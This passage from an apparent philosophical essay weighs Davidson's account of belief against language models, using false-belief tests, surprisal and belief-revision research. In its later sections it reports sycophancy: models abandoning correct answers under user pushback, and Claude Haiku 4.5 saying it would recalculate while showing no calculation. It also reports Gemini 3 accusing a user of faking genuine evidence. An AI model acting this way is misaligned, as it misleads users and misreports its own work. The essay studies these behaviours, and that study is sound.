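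Søgaard's evidence for the third position comes partly from translation. A model arranges words in a space, with related words close together. Researchers can match the arrangements for two languages by shape alone, well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary. They can also match words with the internal states of programs that process images. Søgaard calls this weak reference because it connects words with other representations of things, not with the things themselves. Davidson didn't think that mapping one's surroundings was enough for thought, so he would not accept this as thought either.

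Søgaard's objection to the fifth position also threatens Davidson's demand for a history. Suppose engineers put a model through feedback training, but it already performs so well that the training changes nothing. They now have two identical programs, the original and the chatbot, but according to the fifth position, only the chatbot's words refer to things. People then copy both programs and copy the copies. Søgaard thinks it is absurd that the words in some of these identical files would refer to dogs and the words in others wouldn't, depending on which program the files came from.

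Davidson accepted a very similar conclusion about Swampman, and would presumably accept this one about the files too. But the example makes his position look less attractive, because copying a program is an everyday event, whereas Swampman's creation by lightning is imaginary.

The fourth position has the opposite problem. Søgaard says that if being part of the chain were enough, a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would count as understanding English, so what a model has learned must matter too. He is writing about understanding, which is closer to belief than producing meaningful output is, but he doesn't argue that models hold anything to be true.

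### Mrs Malaprop talks to a model

In Davidson's theory, what an utterance means depends heavily on the listener. He illustrated this with Mrs Malaprop, a character in an eighteenth-century comedy who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. For Davidson, her words have the meaning she intended rather than their dictionary meaning, provided that her listeners understand her that way.

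In *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, Koťátko (2025) describes how a language model could respond to a speaker who says "derangement" and "epitaphs" when she means "arrangement" and "epithets". Both of the words she uses are very improbable in a conversation about a poem. The model could look for words that are probable in their place, choose the ones most similar to hers, and arrive at the words she meant. It could then ask her which epithets she likes best. Koťátko deliberately leaves beliefs and intentions out of this description. He reports a reviewer's remark that GPT-4.5 tends to go along with the speaker in such cases, whereas DeepSeek R1 tends to stick to the conventional meaning.

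So a model can respond as a good interpreter would. But when the model speaks, Davidson's theory requires it to intend its words to be understood in a certain way. Koťátko quotes him as saying that "meaning of whatever sort rests ultimately on intention." Davidson could allow that a model's sentences inherit meaning from their human authors' intentions, but not that the model itself means something by them unless it has its own intentions, which he thinks also require beliefs.

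Koťátko thinks Davidson exaggerates the role of intentions in human conversation, because people often talk just to keep a conversation going, with one stock phrase setting off the next. That is fair about small talk, but a person who chatters emptily about the weather can stop and say what she thinks of it, so her chatter doesn't show that a speaker could do without intentions altogether. Koťátko takes no position on whether models have beliefs. He predicts that people will eventually find it absurd to deny that AI systems make assertions, and argues that philosophers will then have no authority to correct them. That might settle how to use the word "assertion", but it wouldn't answer Davidson's question about belief.

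### A misspelt word

Davidson allowed that one can get to know a person through letters. A stranger's letter is only text, but the stranger wrote it and would answer a different question differently. So exchanging text can put someone in contact with something in the world. People who correspond have also met other people and know what it is to write a letter, but Davidson's remark still raises the question of what a model and its user could have in common if they exchange only text.

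Suppose a user pastes this sentence into a conversation: "The dog on the verandah was definately asleep." She says that "verandah" is misspelt. The model replies that "verandah" is an accepted spelling and that the mistake is in "definately". She looks again and agrees. The model then says that the misspelt word has nine letters. She counts ten and says so. The model goes through the letters one by one and corrects itself.

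This exchange has much of what Davidson's triangle requires. The user and the model both respond to the pasted sentence itself, not to a report of something only one of them can perceive. The user's comments affect what the model writes, and the model's comments lead her to look at the sentence again. The model can also return to it, because it stays in the model's input throughout. Neither can settle how many letters there are just by saying so. This is much closer to what Verheggen asks of two speakers than anything in the training corpus, whose authors can't reply.

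The user sees the sentence as letters, whereas the model gets numbers that stand for chunks of text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain that a common method of making these chunks starts with single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. "Definately" might reach the model as "defin" and "ately", which helps explain why it could miscount the letters. But the misspelling can still affect the model, because "definitely" would normally be split into different chunks. The chunks don't seem to be a worse obstacle than the different retinal images of two people looking at the same dog.

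Davidson's last condition, that the two must be able to recognise disagreement as a mistake by one of them, is harder to establish. A model could write "You're right, there are ten" only because people usually write this kind of thing after a correction. The user could test this by insisting, wrongly, that there are eleven. If the model agreed again, its earlier correction would be weak evidence that it had recognised a mistake. If it disagreed and showed her the count, it would at least be responding to the sentence as well as to her, but this still wouldn't prove that it had the idea of a mistake.

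The answer also depends on what "the model" refers to. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan distinguished a bare language model from the system built around it. The bare model only gives probabilities for the next piece of text. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it gives "Neil Armstrong" a high probability, but Shanahan thought it misleading to say that it therefore knew who had walked on the Moon. He was more open to using such language about a larger system that could check its claims against the world. In a later note, presented as a clarification, he said that he had never meant to dismiss language models as mere predictors and that his concern was with how we use words like "believes".

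The model alone can't take part in the conversation about the misspelt word, because something else has to keep the transcript, choose each token and feed the growing text back in. So the candidate for a place in Davidson's triangle is the whole conversational system, which can still be text-only.

### A dog at the door

Suppose the user types "There is a dog at the door." She is responding to a dog she can see, but the model has only her sentence. It would have received the same sentence if she had mistaken a fox for a dog or made the whole thing up. The model can check her report only against other text. If she had said earlier that she was on board a submarine, for example, it could point out that the two claims don't fit together.

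Like the model, a friend on the telephone can't see the dog at her door, yet he can clearly believe it is there. But he has met other dogs and the model hasn't, and more messages about this dog wouldn't remove that difference.

A defender of machine belief could try to build on the example of the misspelt word. Davidson says that the objects of thought must have affected the thinker only in the most basic cases. For a text-only system, those might be thoughts about words, sentences and the people who type them. If the system met Davidson's other conditions, it could have beliefs about spelling through direct contact with words, and beliefs about dogs through what people tell it, which is roughly how most people come to have beliefs about quarks.

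The comparison with quarks is limited, because people who learn about quarks already know about ordinary objects and can think of quarks as very small parts of them. A text-only system would have to connect words to animals without ever having encountered a physical object. Davidson gives no argument that this is impossible, but inherited meaning doesn't show that it is possible, because a word can mean dog even if its producer has no idea what a dog is.

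## Do language models have the concept of belief?

Davidson holds that a believer must have words that are about something and must also understand that someone can believe something false. Psychologists have tested children for this understanding since the early 1980s, and researchers now give language models written versions of the same tests.

### The book in the basket

John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Mary moves the book to a basket. Where will John look for the book when he comes back?

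John will look in the box, because he didn't see Mary move the book to the basket. Most children under about four say he will look in the basket, where the book actually is. To answer correctly, a child has to keep track of both where the book is and where John thinks it is, and expect John to act on what he thinks. Experimenters often add a version in which John stays and watches Mary move the book. The right answer is then the basket, so a child who had just learned to name the first hiding place would fail.

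Many psychologists therefore concluded that children who pass the test, at around age four, understand belief. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites two conditions for tests of this kind. The character's state of mind must differ from the test-taker's, and no process simpler than thinking about minds should be enough to pass. The second condition is hard to meet with children and much harder with a language model, whose training text contains many stories about mistaken people and probably the psychologists' papers too.

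### Popcorn in a transparent bag

The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that language models did about as well as children on false-belief tests. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for a fuller version in 2024, to prevent models from relying on memory. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) gives GPT-4's score as 75 per cent and adds that Kosinski thought the ability might have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

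The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman had already shown that small changes to the tasks could make models fail them. In one standard task, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original task, still predicted that she would believe the bag contained chocolate.

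Young children make the opposite mistake. They report the facts and overlook what the character believes, whereas GPT-3.5 attributed a false belief to her that she had no reason to hold. It seems to have learned how such stories usually go. *Understanding Large Language Models* mentions that a model trained only on language has never seen a transparent bag, which might excuse the error. But people often write about windows and glass jars, so such a model has plenty of text from which to learn what "transparent" implies.

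In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a battery of tests, including tests of false belief and misdirection. Ackerman reports that GPT-4 did at least as well as people. By the end of that year there was good evidence that a model could pass the standard tests, but also that passing them might not mean much.

### Do newer models still fail?

De Haan and colleagues tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. All of them scored perfectly on three versions of the ordinary false-belief story. The team then wrote fourteen new items based on Ullman's changes, in case his published items had been in the training data. The models passed most of these too, but nearly all of them failed on two kinds of change.

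In one of the difficult stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But nobody shut the flower inside anything, so if it is on top of the suitcase, Adu will see it when he walks in.

De Haan and colleagues think the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. That would put text-only models at a particular disadvantage. But GPT-5, which accepts images as well as text, also scored zero on the two items of this kind. Claude's remark suggests a simpler explanation, which is that it recognised a familiar type of story and stopped checking the details. People do this too. A reader who has met the test before may well say "the chest" without thinking about what Adu can see.

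On more conventional items, some recent models do better than people. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a task on which adults tend to let their own knowledge of the true location bias their judgment of where someone else will look. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100 per cent to the location that fitted the character's belief and about zero to the true location. The older GPT-4o gave erratic answers. On the false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 outscored the human participants by about 25 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 7 points below them, a difference that could be due to chance, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku scored about 55 points below.

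Long conversations are harder for models. FANToM, a test from 2023, tests whether models can track who knows what in transcripts of small talk where people come and go. Its strictest score counts a conversation only if the model answers every question about people's beliefs correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 that year. A post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports a rerun of a fifth of the test on newer models. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people.

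In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard the story. Young children make the same mistake when they assume that someone else knows what they know. The post gives reasons for caution about the exact gap, since another language model did the marking and some questions have doubtful answers. In one, a man greets Nina as Elena, and the model loses a mark for supposing that he has mixed them up. Even so, a few bad questions probably can't explain a 20-point gap.

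### A user who is wrong

In all these tests, a narrator or a transcript supplies both the facts and what the character saw. Davidson's interpreter has no narrator, so when Smith mistakes a neighbour's hose for rain and says "It is raining", she has to rely on her own view of the weather to judge that he is wrong, while still treating him as believing what he said.

A language model is in a similar position when a user says "I believe that p" and p is false. Nobody tells the model that p is false, so it has to rely on whatever its training has led it to treat as true. The mistaken person is also the one it is talking to. The model has to keep track of both the fact that p is false and the fact that this user believes it. Of the tests researchers have given to models, this comes closest to what Davidson asks of an interpreter.

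In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built a test called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) around such cases. They took 1,000 statements, half true and half false, and used each in thirteen kinds of question. In some, they simply ask whether the statement is true. In others, they tell the model that the user or a named person believes the statement, then ask whether that person believes it. A third group concerns knowledge, which differs from belief because nobody can know something false. The test has no stories about moved objects, so a model can't pass by recognising one.

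This first version covered fifteen models. They confirmed that the user held a belief in 92.1 per cent of cases when the belief was true, but in only 54.4 per cent when it was false. When a third person held the false belief, the models confirmed that the person held it in 80.7 per cent of cases.

The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 and covered 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the paper, divides them into those released from May 2024 on, starting with GPT-4o, and those released earlier:

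| | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in checking false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| How much less likely to acknowledge the user's belief if it is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when a third person's belief is false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The newer models acknowledged 95 per cent of the false beliefs held by third persons but only 62.6 per cent of those held by users, according to Dolan (2025) in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*.

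James Zou, who led the study with Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT responds that this is a myth and requests more context, which addresses the facts about brains instead of the user's belief. If a model answers "no" or "undeterminable" because p is false, it is treating the truth of p as the test of whether someone believes p. Anyone who has the concept of belief knows that people can believe false claims and fail to believe true ones.

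This is less damning than it looks. Telling someone that what she just said is a myth normally assumes that she believes it, since otherwise she wouldn't need correcting. "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" is also an odd question, and a friend might reasonably hear it as a request for reassurance about p.

The test is also peculiar because it is so easy to pass: the question contains the answer. A program of a few lines could look for the words "I believe that", compare what follows with the question, and print "yes" if they match. So a perfect score would have been weak evidence that a model has the concept of belief. The low scores are more informative, because they show that something about the truth of p interferes with the models' answers.

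The third-person results show that newer models can treat a claim as false while ascribing it to someone. The tasks reuse the same statements, and a newer model scores 91.5 per cent at judging false ones and 95 per cent at reporting that someone believes them. Even if its mistakes on the two tasks never coincided, it would get both right for 91.5 + 95 − 100, or 86.5, per cent of the statements. A table of facts plus some copying could do this as well.

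### Why the truth gets in the way

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the user-belief task on ten models with public parameters, including the Qwen 3.5 models of 2026, and varied the verb. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones, so the failure persists. With "vaguely remember" and "am certain", the gap was about 50 points.

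The gap reversed with "seriously doubt". When a user writes "I seriously doubt that p. Do I seriously doubt that p?", the answer is again yes whether or not p is true. But the models confirmed the doubt more often when p was false, so they more readily confirmed correct doubts, just as they had more readily confirmed correct beliefs. They were judging whether the user's opinion was correct instead of reporting what it was.

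The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In about 43 per cent of a sample, the main strategy was to check whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, answers that followed such checking were right 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the other answers. Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check facts, and accuracy on false claims across four verbs of belief rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent. When the models were told to check facts, it fell to 37.2 per cent.

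Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models have the ability but misinterpret the question. The instruction's effect doesn't quite prove this, because "yes" is always the right answer in this task, so anything that makes a model more agreeable will raise its score.

Another of their experiments controls for this. They reduced each model's attention to the claim while it was answering. Attention is a set of numbers that control how much each earlier token affects the next one. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent. When the same model had to say whether the false claims were true, where the right answer is "no", its accuracy fell only from 83 to 80 per cent, so it hadn't simply started saying "yes". In the other nine models the effect was small, mixed or absent.

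The confusion explanation seems right for at least a good part of the failures. Developers want assistants to correct misinformation, and an assistant may be so quick to do this that it fails to answer the question. People with a strong urge to correct others behave similarly, and nobody denies that they have the concept of belief. But about one answer in five was still wrong after Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts. They didn't test the leading commercial systems, which may do better.

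### Reading a character's belief from inside the model

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it keeps a character's beliefs separate from the facts or gets the right word some other way. They have therefore looked at the numbers the model computes while producing its answer.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one particular thing from a model's internal activity. In the story about John, "The book is in the box" is false, but John believes it. In stories like this, the probes could pick out what was true from a character's point of view, separately from what was true in the story.

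A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. So Zhu, Zhang and Wang also changed the activity that the probes had identified. They used a test in which a model must infer a character's belief from what she has seen, predict what she will do, or infer her belief from what she does. The changes had large effects on how well the models answered. Both models were small, and without any intervention they often failed to recognise that a character who had seen less might believe something different.

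*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) tests a step-by-step hypothesis about how a model tracks characters' beliefs. The hypothesis is that the model marks which character goes with which object and contents, and looks back to retrieve this information when a question requires it. The researchers run the model on two stories that differ in one respect, such as whether a character could have seen what went into a bottle, and copy some of the internal activity from one run into the other. If that activity carries what the character has learned, the model's answer about what she believes is in the bottle should change from "unknown" to "beer", even though the text of the story is the same. The researchers compare the results of many such swaps with what the hypothesis predicts.

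When these models process simple stories, they have separate internal states for what is true and what a character believes, and the states for the character's belief affect their answers. This is better evidence than test scores because it concerns how the models produce their answers. A model that had only learned to favour the word for the first container would not need these separate states.

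Keeping two records still falls short of Davidson's requirement, which is to understand that a belief can be mistaken. Butterfill's mindreader would also need two records to track how Molly's belief about the rain differs from his own, but he doesn't grasp that one of them must be wrong. Neither experiment shows that the model treats a character's record as mistaken rather than just different.

### Did the models learn the answers?

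Sceptics say that models pass these tests because the tests, the answers and many similar stories are in their training text. Ullman's results are the best evidence for this, and Claude's recognition of a "classic" task also supports it.

Newly written items may still follow the old pattern, as Kosinski's forty did, so a model could pass them by remembering the standard story. Altered items test whether a model's answer depends on the features that make it right. Newer models pass most altered items, so memory of the standard story can't fully explain their performance, but their failures show that it is probably part of the explanation.

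Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured how far the statistics of text will take a model. They used 41 models with public parameters and 192 passages, written for an earlier study, in which someone moves an object with or without the first character watching. Each passage breaks off at words like "John thinks the book is in the", or "John looks for the book in the". The measure is

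log p("box") − log p("basket"),

where p is the probability the model gives to each word and the box is where John left the book. The number should be positive if John was away during the move and negative if he watched. The passages vary which container comes first and which comes last, so a model can't succeed by favouring either.

In 14 of the 41 models, the number depended reliably on whether the character had watched. The best models got 74.5 per cent of the passages right, compared with 82.7 per cent for the 613 people who took the test. One of the best models was trained only to predict text, so this much sensitivity to what a character knows doesn't depend on human feedback. But the average across all 41 models was only 56.4 per cent, and guessing would give 50. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, so the figures are not an upper limit on what models can learn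 from text.

Models also leaned towards the box more after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". People tend to write "thinks" when the thought is doubtful or wrong, and a model can learn this shortcut without learning anything about John. The human readers showed the same bias, about as strongly as a typical model. But what John had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models. So the word "thinks" influences both people and models, though people seem to rely on something else as well.

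Davidson can't easily object that models learn about belief from text, because he held that the concept of belief comes only with language. Children hear a lot of talk about what people think and want, and Trott and colleagues cite evidence that such talk improves children's reasoning about minds. Learning about belief from other people's sentences therefore can't in itself disqualify a model. The model does need to have learned something that applies to new cases, and the evidence that it has is fairly good for simple stories and patchy beyond them. Davidson could still object that a model trained on other people's conversations has not taken part in them, and a false-belief test can't answer that objection.

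### The player who left the room

Attributing a mistake to John doesn't require a model to consider that it might itself be mistaken. In the usual stories, the narrator tells the model where the book is, and nothing in the test could show that the model is wrong.

Ackerman's experiment is the most useful here because the model is one of the characters. It plays a text game in which several people are in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. People put things into the containers, move them, and come and go. At the end, the experimenter announces who must name the contents of one container. The model may tell or ask another player something, or pass. Its team gains a point for a right answer and loses half a point for telling or asking.

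Suppose the model's teammate B sees an apple go into the bag and leaves. Someone then swaps the apple for a ball, and B will have to answer a question about the bag's contents. The model should spend half a point to tell B about the ball. Now suppose the model's own character leaves while B and others stay, and the model will have to answer. The model should ask B, because someone may have changed the contents.

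Ackerman tested 28 models from seven providers. When they had to choose an action without writing out any reasoning, the newest models did as well as people at allowing for what other players knew. None did much better than chance at allowing for what they themselves might have missed. The ten human players did well at both.

Ackerman checked whether the game was just too complicated by asking six of the models plain questions about the same scenes. They were right 99.7 per cent of the time about what a teammate falsely believed, but 61.5 per cent of the time about whether they themselves knew. DeepSeek V3.1, which takes only text, scored 100 and 74.2 per cent. When Ackerman listed what each player knew, the models usually chose well even in their own case, so they had understood the rules.

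When they could write out their reasoning, several recent models reached the human level on the task about themselves as well. Davidson's argument doesn't require an immediate answer, so this success should count. One result suggests, though, that the models reach the answer in a different way. When Ackerman made the other players' beliefs change more often, the models did worse, as expected if they were tracking those beliefs. Making the models' own situation more complicated in the same way did not make them do worse.

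It is also unclear whether the model is reasoning about its own ignorance or only about that of a player in the game. The rules state that a player outside the room doesn't see what happens inside, and the model has to apply this to the player called "you". This goes beyond reasoning about John. But the player's ignorance is part of the game, unlike a model's claims about Turin or Dalmatian puppies, which are its own if anything is.

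### Which concept of belief?

On the robust reading, a model must attribute false pictures of the world to others and recognise what would give someone such a picture. The best recent models do this in short stories at least as reliably as adults. Their errors about Adu's flower and Nathaniel's late arrival concern what a person in a given position could have seen or heard, so the evidence that they meet the second part of the requirement is weaker. Most psychologists would say that children who performed this way had the concept and sometimes made mistakes. That is still the most natural conclusion about models, but it should be more tentative because they have more shortcuts available.

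The case that language models have the concept of belief is strongest on the intermediate reading, which requires only that a model attribute mental states to others, because the internal evidence supports the test scores. Butterfill's interpreter must also recognize that when two people disagree about whether it is raining, one of them is wrong. A model that tells a user her belief is a myth seems to treat her as wrong, but in Suzgun's test the model often then declines to say that she believes it.

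The weak reading requires only that a model grasp that things may not be as it takes them to be, yet it is the hardest to establish. Children may show a similar pattern. Most pass false-belief tests at about four, but a study Ackerman cites found a comparable awareness of one's own ignorance only in children over five. This is puzzling because anyone who fully understood that beliefs can be false would seem to understand that her own can be. Either the models have the general idea of a mistake but don't reliably apply it to themselves, or they can handle other people's mistakes without having that idea. Their success when they can write out their reasoning favours the first explanation. Ackerman's game can't settle the question because its rules state that the player may have missed something. A better test would give a model evidence against one of its own assertions.

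## Can a language model be surprised?

A user tells a language model that she put a coin in her coat pocket. She asks where the coin is, and the model answers that it is in the pocket. Then she writes that she has emptied the pocket and found nothing. The model replies that it was wrong about the coin and suggests feeling along the lining in case the pocket has a hole.

This is about as close as a text-only model can come to Davidson's coin example, which he used to argue that every believer can be surprised. Saying that the model was surprised could mean three different things. The model may have given a low probability to the user's sentence about the empty pocket. It may have changed its answer, so that it would no longer tell her to look there. Or it may have recognised that one of its beliefs was false, which is the only one of the three that would be surprise in Davidson's sense.

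Any of these could happen without the others. The news may have been quite probable, since people who ask where a coin is have often looked for it already. The model could also have changed its answer just by repeating what the user told it.

### Improbable words

Researchers measure how improbable a model found a piece of text by its surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

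surprisal = −log₂ p.

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word the model gave a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word it gave 0.01 has about 6.6 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. When a word reaches the model in several chunks, researchers add up the surprisals of the chunks, as in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026).

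According to surprisal theory, which *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) traces to Hale (2001) and Levy (2008), the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal. Someone who reads "The horse raced past the barn fell" stumbles on the last word, because until then the horse seemed to be doing the racing. Hale showed that, given a particular grammar, surprisal measures how much a new word rules out. If the sentence structures that still fit after the word have 1/64 of the total probability of those that fit before it, the word's surprisal is 6 bits. A reader can stumble on "fell", go back and read the sentence correctly without ever thinking that she had misread it, even though ruling out a structure looks a little like discovering a mistake.

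*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes models as being "more or less surprised" by the words that complete a sentence. This is convenient shorthand, but surprisal measures how improbable a word is, and a false sentence can be more probable than a true one. Suppose a model's training text often repeats the myth that bulls hate red. Given the words "What enrages a bull about the cape is its", the model might give "colour" a probability of 0.9 and "movement", the correct answer, a probability of 0.01. The surprisal is then about 0.15 bits for "colour" and 6.6 bits for "movement". Yet if a user asks the same model whether bulls charge at red, it may well answer that they respond to the movement. In that case, if the model has any belief about bulls, the belief matches the word with the higher surprisal.

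Surprisal can also be high when a model wasn't wrong about anything. In a list of random digits, a good model gives each possible next digit a probability of 0.1, so every digit has a surprisal of 3.3 bits. Similarly, someone watching a lottery draw doesn't find out with each ball that she was mistaken. We also can't learn much from surprisal about how a model arrived at its expectations. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) compared models whose predictions all matched human answers well in a sentence-completion task, and found very different representations inside them.

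### Errors in training

During training, a badly predicted word changes the model permanently. Suppose the sentence about the bull comes up in the corpus, and the next word is "movement". The training procedure calculates how much the model's score for each word should change. The score for "movement" should rise in proportion to 1 − 0.01, or 0.99, and the score for "colour" should fall in proportion to 0.9. The procedure then works backwards through the model and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would help produce these changes.

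The gap between the model's probabilities and the actual word, which engineers call an error, is an error only about the text. If the next document repeats the myth, the same procedure raises the probability of "colour" again. A separate program makes the comparison and never puts the result into the model's input. Afterwards the model gives different probabilities, but nothing in the procedure requires it to represent that it once gave others, let alone that they were wrong. Davidson did not count an unnoticed change of belief as surprise.

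G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model in this first stage of training predicts documents that other people have already finished, so its predictions don't affect what it reads next. Training therefore doesn't reward it for keeping track of what it would have written itself. That changes once engineers have trained it to answer users, because it then reads its own words as it writes.

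### A signal for the unexpected

A model never receives the result of the training program's comparison, but it does receive each actual word just after predicting it, so it could make its own comparison. G. and Lindsey found that models do something like this. They recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public parameters, and averaged it over groups of words to which the model had assigned similar probabilities. The averages lay in order along a curve, from the most expected words to the least. So the model's activity carries information about how unlikely it had predicted the latest word to be.

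This signal also affects the model's confidence about the words to come, which rises after a run of expected words and falls after unexpected ones. G. and Lindsey measure confidence by entropy, the average surprisal of the next token under the model's own probabilities. They gave each of five chat models the answers that all five had written to the same twenty prompts. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, but was roughly 0.1 to 0.6 bits per token in models with about 70 billion.

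Here the model itself registers the mismatch, whereas a researcher can calculate surprisal even if the model makes no use of it. But the signal is closer to being startled by a slamming door than to being surprised in Davidson's sense. It registers only that a word was unlikely, and an unlikely word needn't contradict anything the model would assert, as the sentence about the bull shows.

### Recognition or compliance?

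In the conversation about the coin, the user gave the model a good reason to change its answer. But a model that agreed with whatever the user said last would also have changed its answer, and might also have written that it had been wrong.

One way to tell the difference is to give the model a false correction, such as that "definately" has eleven letters. A model that recognises errors should reject it. A second test is to check related claims. If the coin was the user's bus fare, a model that has taken in the news should conclude that she now needs another coin, but still say that the coat is in the hall. A third test is to ask the model what it said before. It should report that it said the coin was in the pocket, and not claim that it had already suspected a hole. This test is the easiest to pass by copying, because the earlier answer is still in the model's input.

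Belief revision is the study of how reasoners should adjust related claims. In the usual example, someone learns that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety flies. When she learns that Tweety is a penguin, she should give up that conclusion but still believe that Tweety is a bird. *Belief Revision* (2024) used a test called Belief-R, which checks whether a model drops a conclusion when new information undermines it and keeps the conclusion when it doesn't. A model that always changes its mind will therefore fail some items, as will one that never does. The paper concluded that the models of the time were incapable of revising their beliefs, but those models were much weaker than current ones. The test also supplied the premises, so the models were revising a step in an exercise rather than something they had asserted themselves.

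Studies of pushback avoid that problem, since the model first gives its own answer and a user then objects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Llama model this way. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong one in 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of cases. When it was wrong, the same kind of objection led them to the right one in only 12.5 and 14.0 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. But the objections did these two models more harm than good, and models that give up correct answers this readily show little sign of recognising their errors.

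Dropping a correct answer doesn't by itself rule out surprise, however. A student whom a clever friend talks out of the right answer wrongly believes that she made a mistake, so she has the idea of having been wrong even though she misapplies it. The cause of the change is what matters, and *BeliefShift* (2026) likewise distinguishes revision produced by evidence from drift not based on new information. *Who Flips?* (2026) tries to isolate the effect of arguments. A model writes a coherent argument for a wrong option, and the experimenters show this argument, without any social pressure, to a model that has just answered correctly. A model that then changes its answer may at least be responding to reasons, as the student was.

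### One model checks and another gives in

The most informative study of pushback, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), distinguishes models correcting a mistake from models giving in to the user. Huang and Zhang tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with about 760,000 short conversations. Each contains a question, an answer and one line from a user, followed by a request to answer again. A matched version omits only the user's line. Models sometimes change their answers even without an objection, so comparing the two versions shows how much of the change is due to the objection.

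How much a model changes its answer depends heavily on how the user objects. On a set of moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user expressed fair confidence in the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another. Some models showed the reverse pattern. Across ten of the models, how far they moved under one kind of objection was almost unrelated to how far they moved under the other. Models also moved much more on questions where their own answers had varied between attempts. It makes sense to move more when unsure, but with moral questions we can't tell whether a change was for the better.

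Huang and Zhang used an arithmetic task in which a small program updates two counters over many rounds, and the model has to say whether one of them ends up above a certain number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to an objection by calculating again. Without an objection, 15 per cent of its replies contained written calculations. Under four of the six polite objections, between 70 and 91 per cent contained them, and at least 84 per cent of the replies with calculations ended with the right answer. The mild challenge led it to give up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points.

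Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, behaved differently. When the user said they were fairly confident in the opposite answer, it switched sides in 98 per cent of the replies that showed no calculation, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In one conversation, it had worked through 54 rounds and reached the correct side. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value. A model can do some arithmetic without writing it down, but even poor hidden arithmetic should not have made its answers worse.

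Sonnet's behaviour resembles emptying the pocket to see whether the coin is there, because the user's objection contained no evidence about the counters and the model had to produce it itself. In a further experiment, Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's earlier answer with a full derivation that was either correct or had a mistake in one round. Under two kinds of challenge, Sonnet corrected the faulty derivation in 57 and 38 per cent of its replies and abandoned the correct one in only 6 and 4 per cent, so it wasn't just yielding to the challenge. But it was less likely to correct the answer when given the faulty derivation than when given only a wrong value, so the detailed argument helped to hide the error.

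Someone could still object that Sonnet recalculated and replaced one answer with another, which is a change of mind but doesn't require thinking that the old answer was false. If the model returns to the faulty derivation, identifies the round where it went wrong, and explains how the mistake affected later rounds, it is treating the earlier answer as an error with a cause. A new total alone would be much weaker evidence. Huang and Zhang scored which side the final answer fell on and whether the reply contained calculations, and these scores don't show how often Sonnet explained its mistake in this way.

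### The wrong year

Some models make the opposite error and resist true corrections. The blog post *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* includes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's November 2025 account of trying Gemini 3, Google's new model, shortly before its release. The model denied that it was 2025. When Karpathy sent it articles and images from that year, it called them all fake, accused him of producing them with generative AI, and cited tiny details in the pictures as evidence.

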